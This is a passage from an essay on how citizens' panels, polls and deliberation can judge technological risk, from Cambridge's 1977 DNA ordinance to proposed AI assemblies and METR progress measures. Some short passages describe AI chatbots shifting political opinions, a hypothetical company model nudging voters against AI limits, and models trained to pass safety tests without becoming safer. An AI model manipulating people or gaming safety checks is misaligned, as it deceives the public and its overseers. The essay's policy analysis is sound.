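On 7 February the council considered the recommendations. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* describes a stormy session at which Vellucci proposed banning the research completely. When his proposal failed, he voted for the board's recommendations with everyone else, then filed an affidavit recording his continued opposition. Councillor Barbara Ackerman thought the city could not stop the research anyway, because scientists would "do it in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town.

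The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977), which passed by nine votes to none, made these recommendations law:

- Experiments at the P3 level had to use specially weakened bacteria of at least the middle biological grade, EK2. Nobody in the city could do an experiment that the NIH considered more hazardous than that combination.
- Laboratories had to write a manual of procedures, train all their staff, and test their organisms for purity and for resistance to common antibiotics.
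- They had to make every attempt to find out whether the bacteria were surviving inside laboratory workers, for example by examining their gut bacteria, and to report unusual illnesses to the city.
- Each institution's safety committee had to include technicians and at least one member of the community with no connection to the institution.
- Anyone who broke the rules faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the laboratory.

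The ordinance applied to every recombinant DNA experiment in Cambridge, including those of private companies that the NIH guidelines did not bind. It also created a permanent Cambridge Biohazards Committee to inspect laboratories and review proposals. In 1980 the council revived the original board to look into commercial manufacturing (McKibben, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*, 1980). The permanent committee is now called the Cambridge Biosafety Committee (City of Cambridge, *Recombinant DNA Ordinance*, 2022).

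The Cambridge case is good evidence that lay people can learn a technical subject well enough to write workable rules, and that frightened residents won't necessarily forbid whatever they are asked about. It is weaker evidence that the board judged the risk correctly, because the research turned out to be largely harmless. The board only gave advice, and nine elected councillors decided whether to follow it.

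### Consensus conferences and "GM Nation?"

Denmark made lay panels a regular part of its debates about technology. In a Danish consensus conference, a small group of lay people reads about a subject, chooses its questions, puts them to experts in public and tries to agree on a written report. The organisers, originally the Danish Board of Technology, intended the reports to inform both parliament and the public. Members have more control over the questions than members of the Commission's panel had. But a group small enough to write a report together is too small to represent a country reliably, as the calculation for a panel of 12 suggests.

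Britain tried its own consensus conference in the 1990s. In 2003 the government funded something much larger, a national debate called "GM Nation?" on whether farmers should grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. A steering board that included supporters and opponents of GM crops oversaw the debate, which ran from 3 June to 18 July. It cost £500,000, according to New Statesman (2003). The organisers could not afford a systematic evaluation, so a team of academics who had offered to do one became the official evaluators.

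Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2005), in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives*, describe how the debate worked. About 20,000 people attended the public meetings, which were open to anyone and ranged from six large national events to more than 600 local ones. About 36,550 people filled in a questionnaire on paper or on the website. Separately, the organisers recruited 77 people who were not already involved in the controversy, chosen to reflect the make-up of the population, and put them in ten small groups. Each group met twice, two weeks apart, and its members kept diaries of what they found out in between.

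The people who returned questionnaires were strongly against GM crops. GMWatch's *Most Britons 'oppose GM crops'/Read the report* (2003), published by a group that campaigns against the technology, reprints the official analysis. In a sample of 2,045 forms, 54 per cent of people never wanted to see GM crops grown in the United Kingdom, 18 per cent would accept them only if there was no risk of contaminating other crops, 13 per cent wanted more research before a decision, and 2 per cent would accept them whatever the circumstances. Across all the forms, 8 per cent of people were happy with the idea of eating GM food and 86 per cent were not.

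The recruited groups were less hostile. The Open University's *Achieving public dialogue* reports that they also opposed growing the crops commercially in the near future, but wanted to delay rather than abandon them. They were less certain of their views and more willing to see possible benefits, such as cheaper medicines. Over the two weeks, they became more worried about the risks and more convinced of the medical benefits.

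After the debate, the evaluators commissioned a survey from the polling company MORI. According to GMWatch's *Debates on GM criticised*, it found that 36 per cent of people opposed GM food, 13 per cent supported it and 39 per cent were neither for nor against. Some of its questions resembled those on the debate's own forms:

| | "GM Nation?" forms | MORI survey |
|---|---|---|
| Too little is known about long-term effects on health | 93% | 85% |
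| GM crops could help developing countries | 13% | 56% |

The comparison is rough because the wording differed, but it suggests that the people who filled in forms shared the wider public's worries and were far less willing to accept that the crops might do any good. FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004) adds that 79 per cent of those surveyed wanted organisations separate from the government to regulate GM food, so people could be unsure about the crops without trusting ministers.

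The organisers had looked for signs of manipulation by examining 200 of the written answers, and found only three people who had copied out the same list of questions. They also found no significant difference between people who had attended earlier meetings about GM crops and those who had not. These checks found little sign of an organised campaign, but they cannot show that the forms represented the country, because everyone who returned one had chosen to do so. South-west England, with 8 per cent of the population, supplied 22 per cent of the forms.

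The steering board argued that the recruited groups showed the general public was not "a completely different audience" from the activists. Scott Campbell and Ellen Townsend disputed this in a letter to the journal Nature. Both sides had a point, depending on which decision the government had to make. People in both the open meetings and the recruited groups opposed allowing the crops immediately, but only the open meetings showed much support for a permanent ban. The 77 people were also too few to measure opinion precisely. Even if they had been a perfectly random sample, an even split among them could have been off by about 11 percentage points in either direction.

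Margaret Beckett, the minister responsible, had promised to listen, but participants never learned how the debate would affect policy. Some suspected that the government had already decided. In 2004 ministers agreed in principle to let farmers grow one type of GM maize, subject to conditions, but its manufacturer then chose not to sell it. It is therefore hard to say whether the debate changed anything.

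A Danish-style conference would have produced a single reasoned report from people who had all heard the same evidence. "GM Nation?" let many more people speak, but 22 per cent of those who returned a form had not been to a meeting or used any of the debate's materials, including the booklet. For a decision about restricting a technology, the 77 recruited people were probably a better guide to what the public would think after studying the question, though their views received far less attention than the 54 per cent figure.

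### Public panels on AI

The European Commission's panel on democratic resilience met in Brussels in September 2026, online in October and in Brussels again from 20 to 22 November. The Commission announced the panel's 23 recommendations in *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience*. The main topics included AI, political transparency, social media, Europe's dependence on foreign technology, education and inequality. With only three weekends, members could have spent little time on any one of these, whereas the Cambridge board had spent four months on a single kind of experiment.

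The recommendations cover four areas, which are education for citizenship, the distance between citizens and institutions, solidarity between social groups, and "Information and technology". The last is the closest to AI. According to Calea Europeană's *Cetățenii europeni propun 23 de recomandări pentru consolidarea democrației în UE*, it calls for reliable information, safe online spaces and better media education, so that people can recognise attempts to manipulate them and benefit from new technologies while the risks are managed. These aims mostly concern how people encounter AI and hardly address what companies should be allowed to build.

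The official response so far has been friendly and general. The Brussels Times reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, thanked the members for "thoughtful and valuable contributions". The Commission says the proposals will inform its work on democratic resilience. It has not yet had time to do much more, and the members cannot force it to act on the proposals.

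Britain has used public deliberation on the narrower question of how to regulate AI in medicine. The *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* combined deliberative research with opinion polls, surveys, an open call for evidence and discussions with doctors, academics and companies. This gives regulators more information than a panel alone could, but it makes the public's influence hard to trace. A regulator who follows the companies' advice can usually find some members of the public who agreed with it.

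Rose's American examples include the Snohomish Civic Assembly on AI, the Utah Common Ground Panels on AI and Engaged California. Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late* describes Engaged California as an online platform, run by a state office, that has invited residents to discuss how AI affects work and society. Local exercises like these can help a school or a public agency decide how to use AI, but they have much less effect on a company that trains its models elsewhere.

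Organisers also use AI to run panels. The Loop's *Rethinking global governance with AI and deliberation* describes a Stanford University platform, moderated by AI, that has let hundreds of people join national discussions, including forums on AI governance in Taiwan. An AI moderator costs much less than putting a human facilitator in every group. But when the subject is AI itself, organisers should have someone independent check how the moderator treats critics of the technology, because its summaries could favour one side, as a human facilitator's could.

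### What became of the company consultations

AI companies began consulting the public soon after ChatGPT became popular. In 2023 Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, invited Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained an experimental model to follow the resulting principles, and called the project Collective Constitutional AI. Meta worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab on Community Forums, in which people from several countries discussed how the company's technology should behave.

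According to Rose, Meta's forums have grown into a consortium of several companies that asks people around the world how to design AI products. Anthropic's experiment did not become its regular way of writing rules. A philosopher on the company's staff was the main author of the constitution it published in January 2026. Rose writes that many of the early projects seemed "nice to have" and stayed separate from the companies' main decisions.

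In both cases a company set the question and decided what to do with the answers. Neither company asked participants whether it should train a more powerful model. This was reasonable for research on design, and the companies learned something about what people wanted. But it would be misleading to cite either project as evidence that the public approved the development of AI.

Frazier's proposed council of 100 would have more power. Its members would serve for two years and choose three constitutions, or sets of rules for AI models, from a pool submitted by companies, research organisations and members of the public who had collected 100,000 signatures. The government would then buy AI only from companies that trained their models on one of the three. A company could refuse, but it would lose valuable contracts. The council could not decide that a model was too dangerous to build, however,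 and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would screen the submissions for undue risks.

### Whether any panel has been asked to halt AI

No government or company is known to have asked a citizens' panel to rule on whether AI development should stop. Panels so far have mostly considered how people should use AI, how models should behave and how governments should regulate particular uses. Cambridge is still the nearest precedent. Its board could have advised the city to forbid recombinant DNA research, and the council halted the most hazardous experiments while the board deliberated.

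In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang propose a citizens' assembly on the pace of AI that would represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. They compare the situation of AI companies and countries to a "stag hunt", rather than the prisoner's dilemma it is commonly thought to be. In a stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them cooperate, but any one of them can catch a hare alone. Every hunter prefers the stag and goes after a hare only out of fear that the others will do the same.

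Some made-up numbers show what the argument depends on. Suppose that slowing down together is worth 10 to each of two countries, that racing is worth 6 whatever the other does, and that slowing down alone is worth nothing. If a country thinks its rival will slow down with probability p, it should slow down as well when

10p > 6

which means when p is above 60 per cent. Anything that makes the rival's restraint more believable can then change the outcome. But suppose that racing while the rival slows down is worth 12, because the winner would dominate the world. Racing is now better whatever the rival does, as in a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance makes no difference. Landemore and Tang think the first case is closer to the truth, since a temporary lead is worth little if it ends in disaster for everyone. A government that considers disaster unlikely may see things the second way.

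Landemore and Tang say that reassurance requires someone to verify what companies are doing and a witness whom all sides believe. They doubt that evaluators can be that witness if the companies engage them and set the risk thresholds themselves. An assembly would be more independent, but its members could not inspect a data centre, so they would still depend on specialists for the facts. Their main contribution would be to say how much risk people are prepared to accept. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* similarly argues that assemblies are exceptionally well suited to questions about values and acceptable risk, which do not usually require members to diagnose an urgent technical problem.

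Nobody has yet set up such an assembly. A permanent Global Citizens' Assembly was being established in 2025, but it was due to begin with climate change (Patel and Wilson, *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, 2025). Connected by Data is campaigning, through its *Citizens' Track on AI*, to make citizens' assemblies part of international AI governance. In September 2026 it was still working out how communities could run them.

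## Whether the public can judge technical risks

An assembly on the pace of AI would have to say how much risk people are prepared to accept. Critics doubt that ordinary people can do this well, because people often worry about small dangers and neglect large ones. In *The Laws of Fear*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2001) describes how, in the late 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency compared the public's concerns with those of its own experts. The public's top five health concerns included radioactive waste, nuclear accidents and hazardous waste sites, but the experts considered none of these a high priority. The agency was uneasy to find that its spending followed the public's concerns rather than its own.

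### What frightens people

In a study that the psychologist Paul Slovic published with Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein in 1979, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies. A group of experts ranked it 20th. The experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths each hazard caused in a year, but the League members' did not. The League members ranked nuclear power first even though they thought it killed fewer people in an ordinary year than anything else on the list.

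Slovic concluded that most people mean more by "risk" than expected deaths. In his studies, a hazard seemed worse to people if they dreaded it, if it was new, or if they could not control it. They also cared whether they had chosen the risk, whether it fell unfairly on some people, whether it might kill many at once, and whether it threatened future generations. A virus that escaped from a laboratory would raise nearly all of these concerns, while skiing raises almost none. Slovic thought experts who counted only deaths were leaving out legitimate concerns. He described the two views as "rival rationalities" and wanted experts and the public to respect each other's reasoning.

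### Errors and values

Sunstein accepts that such features matter but thinks Slovic claimed too much for them. He thinks the public and the experts disagree mostly because the public has the facts wrong. For example, Americans tend to believe that homicide kills more people than suicide, when the opposite is true. This is a mistake about numbers and can't be defended as a difference in values. People judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic, and murders are easier to recall because they get more publicity.

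People will pay more to avoid a death from cancer than a death from heart disease. This may be because cancer often involves more suffering, and it is reasonable to care about how people die as well as how many. Sunstein agrees that a government may pay special attention to dangers that involve unusual suffering, are hard to avoid or fall mainly on children, but he doesn't think this amounts to a rival kind of rationality.

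Sunstein also questions Slovic's evidence. The researchers supplied the list of features, and people who are already afraid of something will probably describe it as dreadful and uncontrollable. The features also fail to explain some of the rankings. People ranked smoking 9th and marijuana 85th out of 90 hazards, although both are voluntary and familiar. He suspects that they simply believed smoking killed far more people.

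This explanation works for smoking but not for nuclear power, which participants in the 1979 study thought killed very few people in an ordinary year. They feared a disaster, and may well have overestimated how likely or how deadly one would be, which would be a factual error. But someone who thinks one accident that kills 10,000 people is worse than 10,000 accidents that kill one person each is making a value judgement, much like the dislike of large gambles that Kent described in the collider case.

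Sunstein adds that people often see a danger without seeing the drawbacks of removing it. Parents in New York demanded that the city take asbestos out of its schools, although experts thought the risk was small. The parents changed their minds when it turned out the work would close the schools for weeks. Sunstein uses the story, which he takes from the social scientist Howard Margolis, to support relying on experts. It also suggests that lay people can weigh a risk sensibly once they know the drawbacks as well as the danger, which a citizens' panel is supposed to help them do.

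The availability heuristic can also make people too relaxed. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2009) point out in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* that it can push people towards either action or inaction, depending on whether examples come to mind. People may therefore worry too little about an engineered pandemic until the first one occurs, because they have no example to remember.

The Yale law professor Dan Kahan, with Slovic and other colleagues, replied to Sunstein in *Fear of Democracy* (2006). They argue that people's cultural outlooks shape their views of risk, and that risk laws endorse one contested picture of society over another. They concede that leaving such laws to experts might at least keep this conflict out of politics, but they would prefer to find procedures that are both rational and respectful of different outlooks. In December 2006, Kahan and several colleagues tested how people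 with different outlooks respond to the same information.

### The nanotechnology experiment

Few Americans in 2006 knew anything about nanotechnology. Surveys had found that those who did were unusually positive about it, so some researchers expected everyone else to become positive as they learned more. Kahan, Braman and colleagues tested this expectation in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (2008) and published the final version as *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009).

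They surveyed 1,862 Americans online, weighting the sample to match the population. About 1,500 of them read only a short definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read two short paragraphs in random order. One listed possible benefits, including stronger materials, faster computers and better treatments for disease. The other said that research on the risks was inconclusive, but that some nanomaterials might harm the environment or people who inhaled them, and that invisible monitoring devices might threaten privacy and national security. Everyone then rated the balance of risks and benefits from 1 (the risks are much greater) to 4 (the benefits are much greater).

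The survey also measured people's values. Individualists wanted people to be free to make their own way, while communitarians put more weight on the interests of the group. Hierarchical people were comfortable with differences in rank and authority that egalitarians disliked. The largest changes were between people who combined these values in opposite ways:

| Average rating | Definition only | Definition and both paragraphs |
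|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |

The overall average hardly changed, because the groups moved in opposite directions. Kahan and his colleagues attribute this to "cultural cognition", in which people find it easier to believe that something they admire is safe and that something they dislike is dangerous. Someone who likes free markets may be reluctant to accept evidence of a risk that would justify restricting them, while someone who resents big business may accept it readily.

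The shifts were small, since a change of 0.16 is only about 5 per cent of the scale's range. The midpoint was 2.5, so even the egalitarian communitarians who read both paragraphs were still slightly favourable on average. Only about 350 people read the paragraphs, so each cultural group among them was fairly small. The researchers tested only for changes in the direction they had predicted, which made it easier to find one. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that balanced information can divide people, but only weak evidence that the division is deep.

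Knowledge of nanotechnology probably did not make people favourable to it. Among those who read only the definition, 81 per cent of people already familiar with nanotechnology thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47 per cent of the rest. But the familiar group was also less worried about mad cow disease and private gun ownership, and learning about nanotechnology is unlikely to have caused that. Some other trait, such as individualism, probably made people both interested in the technology and less worried about risks in general.

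### America in One Room

The political scientist James Fishkin developed Deliberative Polling, in which a random sample of people answers a questionnaire, discusses the subject over several days and answers the same questions again. Unlike members of most citizens' panels, participants do not write joint recommendations or vote in front of one another, which reduces the pressure to agree with the group.

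*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on a national experiment that tested whether deliberation narrows political divisions in the United States. In September 2019, 526 registered voters spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. They read briefings that experts with opposing views had checked, talked in moderated groups of about 13, and questioned panels of specialists who disagreed with one another. A control group of 844 people answered the same questionnaires but did not attend.

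Participants rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). Republicans and Democrats were sharply divided on 26 of them at the start. By the end of the weekend, the two parties' averages had moved closer on 22 of those. Fishkin and his colleagues count 19 as statistically significant, including one where the gap did not shrink significantly but both parties ended up in favour. The control group barely changed.

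The average Republican rating for admitting fewer refugees, for example, fell from 7.05 to 4.72, and the average Democratic rating fell from 3.30 to 2.39. The gap between the parties shrank from 3.75 points to 2.33, although Democrats had moved further from the middle. Some results went against the left. Democratic support for giving every newborn a government-funded savings bond fell from 62 per cent to 21 per cent. The gap widened slightly on two energy questions, a "Green New Deal" and expanding oil and gas production, but this could be due to chance.

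People also felt warmer towards the other party. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats' rating of Republicans rose by 13 points and Republicans' rating of Democrats by 14, again with almost no change in the control group.

Persuasion's *Deliberation Can Save Democracy* reports that all 26 divided proposals became significantly less polarised, which is true of participants who began at 0 or 10 but not of party members as a whole. Some of those participants would probably have moved inwards anyway, because people at the ends of a scale can't move any further out. The comparison with the control group allows for this, and the change was still significant on all 26.

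It is less clear how long the effects last. Fishkin and his colleagues acknowledge that some faded. But when Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues questioned both groups again about a year later for *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, they found that the groups differed significantly in how they intended to vote.

### Why both results can be true

Kahan's participants read two paragraphs alone, in a survey that took about ten minutes. Fishkin's participants spent a weekend with people who disagreed with them, and could ask experts about anything that seemed doubtful. Someone reading alone can accept the paragraph they like and ignore the other, but this is harder when someone across the table asks why. In earlier Deliberative Polls, people who received only the information changed their minds little or not at all.

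The make-up of the groups matters too. Sunstein cites extensive evidence that like-minded people tend to end up with a more extreme version of their original view after discussing it together, because they hear mostly arguments for one side. Fishkin's organisers assigned people to groups at random and gave moderators a list of arguments on both sides to cover. If they had put Republicans in one room and Democrats in another, they might well have found the opposite result.

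The groups also started from different levels of disagreement. Before reading anything, Kahan's two opposed groups were only 0.08 points apart, so there was almost no gap to close. The parties already disagreed sharply on Fishkin's 26 proposals. On the other 21, which were less polarised, the parties moved significantly closer on only five. Discussion may therefore be better at reducing existing disagreement than at preventing it from forming.

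Mirror bacteria are unfamiliar to the public, more like nanotechnology in 2006 than immigration in 2019, so organisers of a panel on them should not assume that a good discussion will bring its members closer to agreement. They could test this by giving one random sample only the written briefing, giving another both the briefing and the discussion, and comparing each with a control group.

Fishkin's colleagues have started to apply the method to AI. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll with 202 participants from across the United States, 52 more from Colorado, and control groups. The participants discussed the proposals in a Colorado law on algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people. Rose notes that Colorado has since repealed and replaced the law. The Stanford lab's 2026 Industry-Wide Forum, which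 Microsoft and the delivery company DoorDash have joined, concerns AI agents. Neither subject involves the risk of a catastrophe, so these exercises cannot show how well people would judge such a risk.

Even when deliberation narrows a disagreement, participants may agree on something false. Condorcet's jury theorem does not rule this out, because they may all share the same mistake.

### When the experts disagree

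Sunstein's advice to follow the evidence works best when experts broadly agree, as toxicologists do on most of the questions about chemicals that the public gets wrong. It helps much less in deciding whether AI could destroy humanity, because experts disagree about that.

In 2023 Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. The median answer was 5 per cent, while the mean was about 16 per cent because a minority gave very high estimates.

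The answers also depended on the wording. Other researchers in the same survey were asked about the chance of such an outcome *because humans could not control advanced AI*, and their median answer was higher, at 10 per cent. This makes little sense, since losing control is only one of the ways AI might cause extinction and cannot be more likely than all of them together. The vivid description seems to have affected the experts much as publicity about murders affects the public.

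In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, exchanged arguments for months. Afterwards, the median AI expert still put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Both groups underestimated how quickly AI would progress. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance, and the AI experts 8.6 per cent, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and two companies' systems did so in July of that year. This is a reason to trust the superforecasters less about the speed of AI progress, but someone can misjudge how fast a technology will develop and still be right about how dangerous it is.

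In 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical, and asked them to spend two months finding out why they disagreed. The median worried participant first put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25 per cent, and ended at 20 per cent. The median sceptic went from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. The participants were well informed and took the other side seriously, but the final medians still differed by a factor of more than 150.

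A citizens' panel that relied on such witnesses could reach almost any conclusion. Suppose that it hears five experts who say 20 per cent and five who say 0.12 per cent. The ordinary average is

(20 + 0.12) / 2 ≈ 10 per cent

but some forecasters prefer the geometric mean, which gives less weight to very high estimates:

√(20 × 0.12) ≈ 1.5 per cent

If the organisers invite nine sceptics and one worried expert instead, the ordinary average falls to about 2 per cent. If a panel wanted to stop any project with more than a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, its decision would therefore depend on who chose the witnesses and how the members combined their estimates.

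The panel cannot solve this by hearing only the best-informed experts. In a survey of 111 AI experts that Severin Field published in 2025, those least worried about catastrophe also tended to know least about the main ideas in AI safety research. As with nanotechnology, this may be because people who already find AI alarming are more likely to read about its dangers, so the survey doesn't show that reading more would make the others worry more. Employment can also influence opinion. Slovic found that toxicologists who worked for industry were far more optimistic about chemicals than those in government or universities.

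For some decisions, though, the disagreement matters less than it seems to. Even the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is more than a thousand times the three-in-a-million threshold that Pearl Buck attributed to Compton, and in a population of eight billion it means about 30 million expected deaths. Anyone who accepts that threshold has a reason to want restrictions whichever group is right. A panel could therefore decide first how much risk it would tolerate, then check whether the experts' estimates fall on both sides of that limit. It should still treat these percentages as informed guesses, since nobody has calculated them from a tested theory.

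### Polls on slowing or banning advanced AI

Opinion polls seem to offer a quicker way to find out what level of risk people will accept. Three from 2025 all found majorities for caution, but they asked about different things:

| Who ran or paid for it | Sample | Position offered | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on AI (through YouGov, January) | 2,344 British adults | Outlaw the development of AI that is smarter than humans | 60% |
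| Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank (April and May) | 3,128 US adults | Maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | 80% |
| Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns for limits (September and October) | 2,000 US adults | Superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed | 64% |

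In the Gallup poll, 80 per cent chose rules for AI, while 9 per cent chose developing it as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Anyone who wanted both progress and basic safeguards would have chosen the rules, so the 80 per cent were not asking for a halt. The Future of Life Institute's 64 per cent combines people who would never allow superhuman AI with people who would allow it once someone proved it safe. Both groups would vote against allowing it today, but they would split once it was proved safe.

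Wording can matter a great deal in polls, as it did in 2024 when California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test the largest AI models for catastrophic risks. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours regulation, told respondents that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable if they caused a catastrophe without taking proper precautions. Its poll found 59 per cent of Californians in favour and 20 per cent against. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, told respondents that small start-ups might have to pay fines of tens of millions of dollars and that jobs might leave the state. Its poll found 28 per cent in favour and 46 per cent against. The samples also differed, but that alone can't plausibly explain a gap of 31 points in support. Each sponsor had mainly mentioned points that helped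 its side, and the respondents, like the New York parents, reacted to the costs and benefits they could see.

More recent figures can be just as hard to interpret. Rose wrote in June 2026 that nearly eight in ten Americans thought it urgent for the government to pursue AI regulation, but that there was little agreement on how to regulate AI or whom to trust to do it. One person who called regulation urgent might have been thinking of chatbots that talk to children, and another of stopping companies from training more powerful models.

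People will also give opinions they have barely formed. Around 1980 the political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues asked Americans about the "Public Affairs Act", which did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion. People have heard of AI, but few have considered what a ban on superhuman systems would involve, such as inspecting data centres or giving up possible medical treatments. After studying a ban they might support it less, as Democrats did with the savings bond, or more, and we cannot learn which from a poll. Politicians can learn from a poll how voters feel now, which is a reason to hold a proper deliberation but a poor substitute for one.

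### Persuasion by AI systems

People who deliberate about AI may increasingly get their information from AI systems, and these systems can change their minds. In December 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and his colleagues published experiments in the journal Science in which almost 77,000 British people discussed political issues with 19 AI models. Extra training for persuasion made a model up to about 51 per cent more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to about 27 per cent more persuasive. The models were most persuasive when they filled their answers with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Newer models are likely to be at least as persuasive.

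A chatbot can shift opinions even when nobody has told it to persuade. When people discussed questions from America in One Room and Meta's Community Forums with ordinary chatbots, their views changed more than those of a control group. The effect was smaller than when researchers instruct a model to persuade. Views tended to move in the same direction as they had after the original group discussions, which is mildly encouraging because it suggests the chatbots gave people some of the same arguments. But the effect was also similar across models, so if they all shared an error, asking a different chatbot would not reveal it.

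AI persuasion can also correct false beliefs. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in 2024 that a conversation with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 per cent on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. Whether such conversations help or harm a public decision depends largely on who controls the chatbot and what they want it to do.

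Restrictions on AI would affect the companies that control the chatbots. Suppose that voters favour a limit on AI by 51 per cent to 49, that a fifth of them ask a chatbot about it, and that it moves one in ten of those from yes to no. Those who switch make up 2 per cent of all voters, so the limit loses by 51 to 49. The company may not have planned this. It may have trained its model on material that happens to describe such limits as impractical, and nobody outside the company could easily tell.

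Organisers of a citizens' panel have more control than organisers of a public vote. They can ask members which AI systems they use between sessions, have critics and supporters of the technology check those systems' answers, and let some small groups work without AI to see whether they reach a different conclusion.

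## Speed, secrecy and national borders

A citizens' panel could weigh the evidence well and still fail to protect anyone. It might report too late, lack information that a government or company is withholding, or restrict research in one country while laboratories elsewhere continue it.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British academic David Collingridge argued that a society can change a technology fairly easily while it is new, but few people know at that stage what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, companies have invested in the technology and other things depend on it, so change is slow and expensive. His example was the motor car. An early British royal commission worried most about the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads. The commissioners could not foresee how cars would change cities, and cities had come to depend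 on cars by the time people could see the changes.

Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this. He advised societies to prefer technologies whose faults they can discover quickly and correct cheaply, and to be wary of those that need huge installations and many years to build. This is good advice for mistakes that people can undo, but it helps much less with the escape of a virus.

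The dilemma doesn't always hold, because people sometimes know enough early on. Scientists warned about mirror bacteria at least a decade before anyone was likely to make them, using what they already knew about immune systems. Different uses of AI are also at different stages. It is late to decide whether the public should have chatbots, but earlier to decide whether AI systems should design their own successors, since fewer people and businesses depend on that.

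### How far AI advances during a public process

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that a model can do. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long a task can be before the model fails half the time. In 2026 Anthropic estimated that this length doubles about every four months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, estimated nearly the same for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. After m months the length has therefore grown by a factor of

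2<sup>m/4</sup>

Other doubling times are also plausible. METR's average for 2019 to 2025 was about seven months, while in January 2026 it calculated 89 days for the period since 2024, before a correction that lowered the results of recent models by up to a fifth. The table shows the growth at each rate during public processes of different lengths:

| Process | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3 months |
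|---|---|---|---|
| "GM Nation?" debate, about 6 weeks | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |
| A three-month panel | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2 times |
| Cambridge, from newspaper story to ordinance, 8 months | 2.2 times | 4 times | 6.3 times |
| Warnock Committee, from appointment to report, 2 years | 11 times | 64 times | 256 times |

Parliament passed the 1990 Act eight years after the committee was appointed. Over eight years, the four-month rate would mean growth of nearly 17 million times, which is mainly a reason not to project the trend that far ahead.

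The measure has other limits. METR's tasks are tidy and have clear success criteria, and models may improve more slowly at messier work. METR also considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and the best models reached that length in the spring of 2026, so it is hard to tell whether the pace has changed since. A model that can do tasks four times as long is also not necessarily four times as dangerous. The extra ability might add no danger, or it might be just enough for the model to carry out a serious cyberattack without help.

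Some of a panel's conclusions go out of date much faster than others. A briefing on what AI systems cannot do may be wrong by the panel's last session. But if members set a limit on how much risk of death a company may impose on people outside it, better models give them no reason to change that limit.

### Ways to keep up

A standing panel saves the months otherwise spent recruiting and teaching beginners. The German-speaking community of Belgium has had a permanent citizens' council since 2019. Its 24 members serve for 18 months, choose subjects for separate citizens' assemblies and check what politicians do with the recommendations. A council like this for AI could meet within days of an accident. But companies would soon learn who its members were, and after a year of briefings the members might think more like specialists than like the public. Shorter terms would reduce this problem,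 but members would have less experience.

A panel can also agree on triggers in advance, such as a test result that would require a company to stop and wait for a review. The trigger has to come well before the danger. If the relevant ability doubles every four months and a review takes eight months, the trigger should be at a quarter of the dangerous level. For a three-month review, it can be at about 60 per cent of that level.

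This assumes someone can tell when a model reaches the trigger. According to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University in Beijing has cautioned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. A company might also train a model to pass a particular test without making it safer. Having outsiders run the tests would help, as would treating accidents, as well as test scores, as triggers.

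The remaining option is to stop the technology while people deliberate, as Cambridge did with its riskiest DNA experiments. Stopping gets harder the later it happens, because a few biologists can wait six months more easily than a company with billions of dollars' worth of idle computers. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has said that even slowing its internal development put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed a legal speed limit on AI systems that build their successors. This would avoid repeated stops, but regulators would need a reliable way to measure the speed.

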